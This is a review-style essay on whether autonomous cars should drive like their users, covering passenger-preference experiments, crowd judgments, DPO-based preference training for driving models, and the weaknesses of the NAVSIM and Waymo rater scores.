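Fixed rules still leave the car many lawful trajectories. Methods that learn to choose among them from recorded drives assume that people want a car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by having people ride in a car that, unknown to them, copied their own driving.

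### Riding with your own driving style

Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. In a later session they rode as passengers through parts of the route, driven in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. In pilot runs, some people recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. The researchers therefore changed the scenery, shuffled the manoeuvres and smoothed the recorded steering.

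Each driving style had a defensiveness score, based on features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Participants rated the styles on four driving tasks. On average, the style they rated highest was more defensive than their own (p = .012, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 80 such experiments). The test treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task.

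Participants also rated how similar each style was to their own driving. The style they believed was theirs correlated at .86 with the style they preferred, where 1 would be a perfect match, but at only .40 with their actual style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But participants may have liked a ride first and then assumed the style was their own because it seemed sensible. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

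Preferences also changed with the task. The shift towards defensive driving was significant on only two of the four tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached quickly, and stopping at a light before turning left. On a third, where the car ahead slowed down and the participant had to pass it and merge back, participants on average chose a more aggressive style than their own. The available options may explain part of this reversal. Even the "defensive" car scored −0.22 on that task, on a scale where the average participant should score about 0, so anyone with a typical style who chose it was choosing a more aggressive one. One participant, who was riding with their own style without knowing it, complained that it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

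### What this means for demonstrations

An algorithm that learned perfectly from these students' drives would have followed other cars more closely, or braked later, than many of them wanted as passengers. More recordings would not correct this systematic bias. Adding a fixed amount of caution would not work well if the difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven depends on the person and the manoeuvre. Basu and colleagues suggest learning this difference from other kinds of input, and in later work they tried to do this by asking people for reasons.

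It is still common to assume that people expect an automated car to drive much as they do, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from this premise in *STAGE*. To reduce the number of human answers they needed, they wrote rules that judge which of two drives is more aggressive. Users can set the style themselves afterwards, so they aren't tied to their own habits. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) argues for collecting feedback while the driver assistance is in use. The usual test of a personalised system is how closely it copies the driver's recorded style. The paper also criticises this test, which a car could pass while still annoying its owner.

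### What people say they want

A sample of fifteen students is too small to show how widespread the preference for a more defensive car is. *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (Craig and Nojoumian, 2021) surveyed 352 people about how they drive and how a self-driving car should drive in the same situations. The survey scored each answer 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. Driving more than 5 mph over the limit on a highway, for example, counted as 1. The average score was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the car they wanted. The gap was wider among women (0.470 and 0.336) than among men (0.497 and 0.439).

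Among people who said they trusted AI or self-driving cars, the two scores did not differ significantly. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do, but the data don't establish that, because a real difference can go undetected in a small group and the statistical test did not account for each person having given both scores. Trust does not seem to depend much on how people drive. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) found, in a preliminary analysis of 206 people, no significant correlation between trust in automated cars and self-reported errors or risk-taking.

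The survey and the study by Basu and colleagues both found that people want a more defensive car, but their results are not fully consistent. The students in Basu's study mostly preferred the style they believed was theirs, while the survey respondents wanted a gentler style than the one they believed was theirs. Perhaps people will admit to speeding but hesitate to ask a machine to do it.

Surveys are a good way to measure such attitudes in many people. However, these respondents came from social media, a polling site and university e-mails, so they were not a random sample. Someone who asks for a "moderate" following distance in a survey may also feel differently when travelling 20 metres behind a lorry.

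### Simulators that move

The students in Basu and colleagues' simulator could not feel the car brake or turn. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) tested participants on a rural road with more than 30 curves in a simulator with a motion system. The simulator controlled the speed, so the styles differed only in steering. Ten of the 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, which may have removed those who would have minded sharp cornering most.

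The remaining 32 participants gave the highest comfort rating, 8.4 out of 10, to a passive style that cut corners less and moved away from oncoming trucks. Keeping strictly to the lane centre scored 7.9, a replay of the participant's own driving 7.1 and a sporty style 5.8. Only 18% clearly recognised their own replay. Half the participants had never driven a simulator before, so the replays may have scored poorly partly because they reproduced clumsy steering. Opinions of the replays also varied more than opinions of the passive style, and some participants liked their own driving best.

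In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let fourteen participants design a driving style instead of choosing a preset one. Participants drove on a simulated motorway, then adjusted the automated car's settings on a screen while it drove. With their settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the lane centre and left more distance to the car ahead. Participants may not have chosen all of these differences, because an automatic controller probably steers more smoothly than a person at any setting. The longer following distance is better evidence of their preferences, since they could adjust it directly.

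In a doctoral thesis, Peng compared two human-like driving styles with a more robotic one. People, including those who enjoy thrills, found the defensive human-like style the most comfortable. Comfort was associated with several measures of sideways and turning motion, but with only one measure of motion along the road. An objective that represents comfort only by braking and acceleration would therefore leave out much of the motion associated with these passengers' comfort.

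### On the road

A study on a German motorway partly contradicts this. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees, none of whom worked on driver assistance, to drive half of a 71-kilometre route as usual and the other half the way they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 for very defensive to 1 for very aggressive, they averaged .38 for their usual style and .36 for the one they wanted, not a significant difference (p = .272). Either they wanted their own style or they couldn't demonstrate the one they wanted, a difficulty Basu and colleagues had anticipated.

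The participants then rode the same route in the passenger seat of a car that drove defensively, averaging .18. A safety driver supervised the car's assistance system, which the researchers presented as more capable than it was. The 23 people whose own style was close to the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3. The other 19, who drove more aggressively, gave it an average of 1.83.

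This suggests that people are more comfortable with a style like their own, but the effect was small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the cautious drivers may have been easier to please. Nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did, so the study couldn't test whether that mismatch is worse.

About 92% of the safety ratings were positive, and they showed no relation to how far the car's driving style differed from the participant's. The ratings measured how safe participants felt. Most participants, for instance, did not know when German law allows overtaking on the right. The car overtook on the right only when it was legal, but people who would not have chosen its style rated these manoeuvres at 0.45 for safety, compared with 2.60 among those who would.

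Such ratings are more realistic in real traffic but harder to compare, because no two participants meet the same cars. In a simulator, every participant can meet the same truck at the same bend, so a difference in ratings is easier to attribute to the driving style, but the ratings are less realistic because nobody is in danger. Test tracks offer a compromise. Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026), in *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, took 41 people for rides in a real automated car and varied how hard it braked at pedestrian crossings and blind intersections.

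None of these experiments observed what people choose when they use a car every day, such as which setting they keep or how often they take over. Feedback from everyday use could show this, though a driver who presses the accelerator may be late for work rather than unhappy with the car's style. Even everyday choices would reveal little about collision risk, because following too closely usually doesn't end in a crash and people can get used to it.

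### How steady the answers are

The experiments show more about how people differ than about whether one person would give the same answer twice. Nobody in the experiments described here judged the same pair of drives again on another day. In Karagulle and colleagues' simulator study, the weights fit the answers closely, but this shows consistency only within a session.

People's answers about driving style may shift with the weather, the perspective they are asked to take and their experience of automated driving. Haselberger and colleagues found that the comfort rating of the sporty style fell from 6.3 in clear weather to 5.3 in rain, while the rating of the passive style barely changed. Vasile and colleagues asked people to rate their own driving from 1 (calm) to 5 (sporty). The average was 2.62 when people rated themselves from their own perspective and 2.90 when they imagined how a passenger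 would describe their driving. Trust in automated systems rose from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5 after a single ride. If trust affects how people want to be driven, their preferences may change as they get used to the car.

Fatigue limits how many questions researchers can ask, as Karagulle and colleagues found with their fifty pairs. Haselberger and colleagues tested only four styles because their session already took two hours. Both studies give good reasons to keep sessions short, but they don't show how quickly answers get worse.

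Developers also use ratings of short clips to train driving models, so it matters whether such ratings predict satisfaction with a whole ride. Haselberger and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They asked people how relaxed they felt at set points along the road, and on average these ratings put the four driving styles in the same order as the questionnaires after each ride.

Vasile and colleagues compared the ratings of people who would choose the car's driving style with those of people who would not, and found a significant difference in only seven of 43 types of situation. One of the seven was the choice of lane, which the first group rated at 0.21 for comfort and the second at −1.21. A clip of the car holding a steady speed might therefore show little about whether someone would want to ride in it again.

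Some discomfort also builds up during a ride, so a clip of a few seconds could not reveal it. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents this effect in a test case with an invented passenger, whose satisfaction falls by 4 points for every point of motion sickness.

### A crowd judges from outside

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) asked people which of two videos showed the more reasonable driving, not which ride they would enjoy. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving car company Motional, hired 65 people online, who gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs of simulated drives.

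The researchers then tested how well different models predicted the crowd's overall judgment from violations of 14 driving rules. The weighted sum in the table is the noisy-choice model with these violations as features. The rulebook uses a ranking of the rules that experts chose without seeing the answers, and a small decision tree decides the pairs that the rulebook cannot rank. The random forest combines many decision trees and is harder to interpret.

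| How the annotators split | Pairs | Weighted sum | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 or closer | 180 | 54.3% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| Up to 70:30 | 146 | 65.3% | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Up to 80:20 | 325 | 70.6% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Up to 90:10 | 268 | 80.8% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| More one-sided than 90:10 | 763 | 90.4% | 86.8% | 93.3% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 79.1% | 78.4% | 82.3% |

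More than nine in ten annotators agreed on 45% of the pairs, but they were almost evenly divided on 11%. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's overall judgment 84.1% of the time. The experts' fixed ranking did nearly as well as weights learned from the answers, so putting safety rules first reduced accuracy only slightly.

It also prevented a serious error. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one video and another vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 judged hitting the vehicle more reasonable, and the rulebook ranked the pair the same way. The weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable, even though they had been trained on the crowd's answers and about 14% of the pairs contained collisions. The five annotators who disagreed may have misread the video, because the images did not always make collisions clear.

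Other pairs count against a strict ranking. In one, the car either passed very close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, but all 14 annotators preferred that the car stray slightly. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data. This would match the annotators' judgment better, but the rule's protection would then depend on the threshold.

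The answers also exposed faults in individual rules. When a car passed pedestrians on the road, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a slower pass to a much faster one, although the slower pass scored as the worse violation of the rule for keeping clear of pedestrians. The experts had given speed too little weight in that rule. When pedestrians were off the road, all 14 annotators thought it too cautious to change lanes just to give the pedestrians more room.

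The drives were not meant to represent safe automated driving, and each broke four of the rules on average. The simulated world had no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users did not react to the car. Helou and colleagues also note that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, so the study is better evidence about how people want a car to behave in traffic than about how they want the ride to feel.

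### Who is asked

Basu and colleagues' participants were students aged 18 to 31, and Haselberger and colleagues' averaged 29. Vasile and colleagues' participants were older, but they all worked for a carmaker and tended to like technology. For *How Do Older Passengers of Automated Vehicles Experience Comfort on Road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) interviewed older people, who stand to gain mobility from automated cars. The participants in the first three studies were all drivers, so those results may not apply to passengers who have never driven.

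Some researchers have asked people outside the car for their views. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), drivers on a simulated motorway judged an automated car merging from a slip road. One complained that it "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another criticised its abrupt changes of speed. Several kept a larger distance when its behaviour seemed reckless. A cautious passenger might welcome a car that keeps slowing down to look for a bigger gap, but this hesitation can make it harder for the driver behind to predict what the car will do.

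These experiments did not ask pedestrians or cyclists about their preferences, although they have the least protection in a crash. Carlowitz and colleagues asked passengers how braking at a pedestrian crossing felt, but someone on the crossing may care more about how early the car visibly slows down. Helou and colleagues came closest to including that point of view, with a rule that the car must slow down enough to show people in its path that it has detected them. But they required every annotator to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, and the videos the annotators watched contained no cyclists.

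## Tests of driving models trained on human preferences

Judgments like those of Helou and colleagues' annotators can also help train the model that drives the car. In many newer systems, a neural network takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory. These systems have no list of features whose weights a person's answers could adjust, so developers use preferences to adjust the network itself. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage recipe. The network first learns to imitate recorded human drives. Preference post-training then makes preferred trajectories more likely and rejected ones less likely, though the preferences rarely come from a passenger.

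### Why imitation drifts

In imitation learning, the network trains only on scenes from drives that a person kept on course. On the road, each new scene depends on the network's previous actions, so small errors can add up. Yang and colleagues give the example of a slight deviation from the lane centre that grows until the car leaves the drivable area.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 15 m/s in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with its heading off by one degree. It drifts sideways by 26 centimetres a second and crosses the line after a little over 3 seconds. Human drivers would correct the error long before that, so recordings of their driving contain few scenes that start near the edge of a lane, and a network trained on them has few examples of the correction to learn from. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe an early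 remedy of artificially disturbing the recorded drives so that the training data included recoveries.

Another problem with imitation is that it usually penalises the distance between the network's trajectory and the human's, regardless of the direction of the error. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveDPO* that this makes no sense in emergency braking. If a driver stopped 2 metres short of the car ahead, a plan that stops 3 metres earlier is safe and one that stops 3 metres later hits the car, but both have the same squared error.

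### The preference loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the network on pairs of trajectories for the same scene. For each pair, it minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y_w | o) / π_ref(y_w | o)) − log(π_θ(y_l | o) / π_ref(y_l | o)) ] )

Here o is what the car observes, y_w is the preferred trajectory and y_l is the rejected one. The network now assigns probability π_θ to a trajectory, and a frozen copy made before post-training assigns it π_ref. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred trajectory more likely, and the second is positive if training has made the rejected one more likely. The first minus the second measures how far training has shifted the network toward the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one.

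The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted chance that someone would pick y_w. The minus sign and the outer logarithm make the loss small when that chance is close to 1. The formula for that chance is the noisy-choice model for two options, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of each trajectory's score.

If a network maximises its average score R minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, the best probabilities are proportional to π_ref · exp(R/β). Solving for R gives β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a constant for the scene. The substitution works because this constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers therefore don't need to write down or fit an objective.

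At the start of training, the network and its copy assign the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Shang and colleagues use, doubling the probability of the preferred trajectory and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the preferred trajectory's probability and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth lowers the loss by the same amount. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred trajectory becomes less likely, and it does not control which other trajectories gain the lost probability. Shang and colleagues add further terms to the loss to limit such drift.

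### Waymo's raters

The driverless-taxi company Waymo has published people's direct ratings of trajectories. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded scenes of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. For each scene, a model generated up to 64 trajectories, and software narrowed them down to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. Trained raters then chose three, at least one of them good, and scored them.

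Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Under these deductions, a trajectory whose only fault is a near miss scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and drives inefficiently. That is above 6, which Xu, Lin and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory. Raters may deduct more when a trajectory has several faults, so a serious collision would probably score lower.

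These ratings measure the judgment of trained staff applying Waymo's five criteria, none of which covers how the ride would feel. The raters could also see what the other road users did next, information the car could not have had when selecting its action.

To score a new model, the researchers compare its trajectory with the three rated ones. If the model's trajectory is close enough to a rated one, it receives that trajectory's full score s. Otherwise it receives

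s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance between them divided by the permitted distance, taking whichever of the sideways and lengthwise values is larger. At 11 m/s or more, the permitted distance after 3 seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. After 5 seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. The model keeps the best of its three scores at each of the two times, and the Rater Feedback Score is the average, with anything below 4 raised to 4.

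A model can therefore pass 90 centimetres closer to a cyclist than the top-rated trajectory did and still get full marks. A model that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left still scores 4. In the 479-scene validation set, changing one perfect result to the worst possible one lowers the average by only 0.013. The score reasonably summarises how often a model drives roughly as the raters wanted, but it barely reflects rare disasters.

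The Rater Feedback Score captures something that distance from a single target trajectory misses. Xu, Lin and colleagues found only a mild relation between the two measures among 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard. One submission, WayNet, was among the closest to the target, but its Rater Feedback Score was well below most others. The best submission with a detailed report scored 7.99, and its developers had used the Rater Feedback Score as the reward in training.

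### A vision-language model as the judge

Human ratings are slow to collect, so *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to supply the preferences. The driving model proposed 12 trajectories for each scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that processes images and text, received recent camera images and a top-down drawing of each trajectory. As instructed, it considered the scene, the important objects and the risks before picking one trajectory. Pairing that choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 preference pairs per scene.

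The researchers tested the result against held-out human ratings from Waymo. The imitation step in the table trained the model on the highest-rated trajectory for each scene.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Average distance from target trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
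| Imitation and Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Gemini's preferences stood in for human ones, but this test measured human judgments. The total gain was 0.87 points, of which 0.55 came from imitating trajectories that people had rated highly and 0.32 from adding Gemini's preference pairs. Without the imitation step, Gemini's pairs improved the score only slightly and moved the model further from the target trajectory.

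In the last two rows, the advantage of training on Gemini's preferences over human ratings may come from the number of pairs, since Gemini provided 11 per scene and the human ratings only three. When Gemini picked from the original driving model's 12 trajectories, its picks scored 7.30, barely better than the 7.23 for the trajectories to which the model gave the highest probability. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues attribute the small gap to the scoring method, which doesn't count improvements within the permitted distance.

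In one example, a pedestrian is almost across the road at a point with no pedestrian crossing. The original and imitation-trained models hold back, while the model trained on Gemini's pairs drives on more briskly, much like the top-rated trajectory. The researchers count this as better understanding of the situation, though the pedestrian might have preferred the more cautious driving.

### The NAVSIM score

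The NAVSIM benchmark uses a simulation instead of ratings, in which the car follows its planned trajectory for 4 seconds while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* defines the score as the product of a collision term (NC), a drivable-area term (DAC) and a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), with weights of 5, 5 and 2. Progress is relative to that of a rule-based planner with perfect information, and TTC is 1 if the car always stays more than a set time away from a collision.

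| Drive | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| On the road but jerky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| On the road but no progress | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Fast, smooth and off the road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The last drive is perfectly comfortable and makes full progress, but it scores zero because the formula multiplies by its DAC of zero. If DAC were instead added to the sum with a weight of 5, the same drive would score 12/17, or 0.71. Unlike most of the objectives that Knox and colleagues audited, the formula also ranks a collision with another road user below standing still.

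This protection applies only within a single scene. A planner's overall score is an average over about 12,000 test scenes, so better progress in many scenes can make up for leaving the road in a few. The overall score can't be calculated from the averages of the separate terms, and *S2Planner* warns against putting them into the formula. Suppose a car leaves the road in one scene but is otherwise perfect, and stays on the road in another with a weighted average of 0.6. Its scores are 0 and 0.6, which average 0.3, but the formula applied to the averaged terms gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

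The second version of the benchmark covers more traffic rules. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), it adds two multipliers, one for driving in the correct direction and one for obeying traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping to the terms that can be traded off, which already included progress and comfort.

### Pairs chosen by a formula

Shang and colleagues used the NAVSIM score to choose their preference pairs. Their network assigns a probability to each of 8,192 standard trajectories. They first trained it to favour trajectories that were close to the recorded human drive and scored highly. For each scene, they then drew 1,024 trajectories from the network and chose the best on these two criteria combined as the preferred one. As the rejected one, they chose the trajectory closest to the human's among those that scored below 0.3. The network therefore learned to distinguish good trajectories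 from dangerous ones that closely resemble the human drive.

| Training signal | No at-fault collision | In drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| NAVSIM score | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

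With imitation alone, the car left the drivable area in 8.8% of the 12,000 scenes. The combined signal reduced this to 2.7%, and preference pairs reduced it to 1.9%, or about 230 scenes. Most of the improvement therefore came before DPO. When the rejected trajectory was simply the worst by the combined standard, the final score was 89.3 instead of 90.0. The best earlier methods in the comparison scored 88.1 and 88.0.

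The researchers assumed that a good drive resembles a human's and scores well, rather than asking people which trajectory they preferred. They then tested the network with the same formula they had used to choose the pairs. The test shows that DPO can teach a network to follow a formula, but it is weak evidence that people would like how the network drives.

Shang and colleagues also tested their model on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where the car's actions affect what it sees next. The model completed 30.6% of the routes without a violation, compared with 30.0% for the best earlier method in their comparison, a difference of one or two routes. Its comfort score was well below those of two of the earlier methods. They did not report a Bench2Drive result for the model without preference training, so the effect of that training on these routes is unknown.

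*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement from labelling individual trajectories as desirable or undesirable instead of using pairs. The labels again came from a formula based on the NAVSIM terms and similarity to human driving. The model's score rose from 88.3 to 89.6.

### Habits and instructions

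Preferences can also be learned from a driver's own habits. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people driving 20 scenarios in CARLA with a steering wheel and pedals, and asked them about their background and driving experience. A network turns each person's answers into a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the person, and is trained to make the embedding match how that person drives. The car also responds to remarks such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work".

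The model was trained with a reward function rather than DPO. For each situation, it produces four possible actions, the reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones of the four more likely. When the model is learning a driver's habits, the reward is similarity to the driver's recorded actions. When it is learning to follow instructions, the reward is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. A language model proposed the weights for each instruction, and experts reviewed them.

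Ten evaluators then compared the car's driving with recordings of the person it was meant to resemble. They rated the similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10 for four drivers, two of whom the model had not seen in training. An earlier method that adjusts only the balance between speed and comfort scored between 3.5 and 6.2. Nobody asked the drivers whether they wanted to ride in the car. Many people in the earlier experiments preferred a more defensive style than their own, so a close resemblance may be a fault.

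On Bench2Drive, where the researchers ended a drive at the first collision, the car completed 71.6% of routes successfully with conservative instructions but only 67.4% with aggressive ones. When they fixed the reward weights so that instructions changed only the time-to-collision and comfort thresholds, the success rates were nearly equal, at 71.1% and 71.0%, but the two driving styles were harder to tell apart.

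Aggressive instructions raised the weight on efficiency and lowered the time to collision at which the safety reward stopped. A passenger who says they are late can therefore change what counts as safe in training. In emergency-braking scenes, one driver's version of the car fell from 95.1 to 84.0 on Bench2Drive's driving score after an aggressive instruction, while the other three fell by 1 to 2 points. Each type of scene had only three test routes, so a single bad drive could explain the larger fall. Even the aggressive version was at least as successful as the base model, which completed about 66% of routes in every style.

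### Moments when a person took over

Drivers also express dissatisfaction by taking the wheel. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of 11,162 takeovers from supervised production cars in three Chinese cities. Each recording covers 30 seconds before the takeover and 30 seconds after.

Takeovers show how drivers behave on real roads, but their meaning is uncertain. Drivers sometimes intervene when the car's plan was fine and sometimes react too late. About 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, which has little to do with driving style. Training the car to copy what the driver did would also teach it to wait until the last moment.

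The researchers therefore generated alternatives for the seconds before each takeover. They shifted the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and added random variations of the car's own plans. A second network learned to score these candidates. In normal driving, it learned to favour the candidate closest to what happened. In the 6 seconds before a takeover, it also learned to score the recorded trajectory lower than the alternatives. If an alternative then scored clearly higher than the recording, it became the new training target.

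This method needs no pairs, because a takeover shows that something was wrong with the recorded drive but not which alternative the driver would have preferred. The scoring network has to predict that alternative. It also has to reject bad candidates, since some corrections left the drivable area when the researchers moved them forward.

The tests used scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings. The car replanned continually and received new images from its current position, but the surrounding traffic followed its recorded path. A drive succeeded if the model produced valid trajectories and the car passed automatic checks for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs.

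| Scene | Original model | Copying the drivers | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 79.0% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All 587 scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The new method succeeded in 63 more scenes than the original model and 37 more than direct copying, which did slightly worse than the original model in two types of scene. This is the strongest safety result among the five sources of preferences, because it starts from real failures and counts collisions. Still, the improved car failed in 108 of the 587 difficult scenes. Success also depended heavily on the settings, falling to 75.9% on almost the same scenes with three time shifts instead of five. If the researchers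 chose the settings by their results on these scenes, the success rate on new scenes would probably be lower.

None of these tests asked drivers whether the new behaviour was what they had wanted. Fewer collisions are an improvement whatever drivers prefer, but applying the same method to takeovers about following distance or speed would rely on an untested guess about why the driver intervened.

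### Why a good score is no guarantee on the road

On the road, a car can only estimate the NAVSIM score. Chen, Wang and colleagues' planner, for example, predicts each term of the score and picks the trajectory with the highest combined value. It adds the logarithms of the terms, so a drivable-area term near zero lowers the total more than good progress can raise it. But this only helps if the predicted term is near zero.

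Suppose one trajectory stays on the road with a progress of 0.8. Another leaves it with a progress of 0.9, but the network misjudges the kerb and predicts a drivable-area term of 0.95 instead of 0. If every other predicted term is 1, their formula gives

on the road: log((5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) / 12) = −0.087

off the road: 0.5 · log(0.95) + log((5 × 0.9 + 5 + 2) / 12) = −0.068

The planner picks the trajectory that leaves the road. With the correct value of 0, its score would have been minus infinity.

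Shang and colleagues' network outputs the trajectory to which it assigns the highest probability, with no separate predictions to check. DPO has made dangerous trajectories less likely in the training scenes, but its loss contains no condition that forbids them and has no direct effect on trajectories that never appeared in a preference pair. In an unfamiliar scene, a dangerous trajectory can still be the most probable.

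More training can make such errors rarer, but ruling out a trajectory altogether requires a separate check while the car is driving, such as a safety filter. That check also relies on the car's measurements. Guan and colleagues list safety assurance while driving as an open problem for such systems.

### What the benchmarks miss

Because NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, it misses some dangers. If a car merges so close in front of a lorry that the recorded lorry hits it from behind, NAVSIM does not count the collision as the car's fault. Replay can also be too strict, because a real driver might have slowed down. To check how much this matters, NAVSIM's developers ran 151 planners in a longer simulation. The NAVSIM score predicted the results much better than distance from the human's trajectory did, and replacing the replayed traffic with simple reacting vehicles made little difference. But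 those vehicles only followed lanes, so the check didn't cover drivers who swerve or refuse to give way.

In NAVSIM, the model also plans only once per scene. The gradual drift that motivates post-training cannot appear, because the car never has to plan again from its own mistaken position. The benchmark's second version partly addresses this by adding scenes in which the car starts from a shifted or rotated position, as Kirby and colleagues describe. Errors can build up over a whole drive in Bench2Drive and in Ren and colleagues' reconstructed scenes. None of the results reported for the five methods come from tests on real roads.

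Scores near the top of the scale have become hard to interpret. With extra simulated training data, Kirby and colleagues' planner scored 94.6 on the first version of NAVSIM, close to the human drivers' 94.8, but for different reasons. The planner made more progress (91.6 against 87.5), which made up for leaving the drivable area in 0.8% of scenes. The human drivers never left it in the test, partly because NAVSIM's developers had removed every scene in which the human's drive scored below 0.8. This filter removed faulty data along with any real human mistakes.

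Another problem is that fixed thresholds give a trajectory that only just meets the time-to-collision limit the same score as one with a wide margin, so training a network on the score does not encourage it to keep a larger distance. The same problem occurred with comfort in Zhu and colleagues' work, where the planner's jerk rose without affecting its comfort score.

Human ratings don't use fixed thresholds, but they depend on what the raters are told to penalise. Waymo's raters deduct a point for overly conservative braking, although many passengers in the earlier experiments preferred a cautious car. Different instructions could reverse some of the raters' preferences, and a model trained on the resulting ratings would drive differently. Instructions can also make up for a formula that is too rigid. Xu, Lin and colleagues argue that a car may reasonably go partly off the road to avoid an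 emergency, and their raters can give such a swerve full marks, whereas it would score zero under NAVSIM.

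## What a driver or passenger may choose under traffic law

Waymo's raters could give full marks to a car that swerved partly off the road in an emergency, and California law makes a similar allowance. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulations of the California Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a company that wants to deploy driverless cars in the state to certify that it designed them to obey traffic law, except where breaking it makes the occupants or other road users safer. The exception doesn't cover a passenger who is late for a flight, so as the rule is written, passengers can only choose among lawful trajectories.

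When a car breaks the law, who is responsible depends mainly on whether a person was supposed to be supervising it, and much less on who chose the driving style.

### The driver who said he wasn't driving

In the summer of 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver told them he wasn't driving and had Autopilot on. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* identifies the system as Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver assistance. Police gave him a ticket and released a video of the stop. Blyn (2026) reported their warning to other motorists on 5 August in *Police issue warning after man in self-driving car says he wasn't responsible*.

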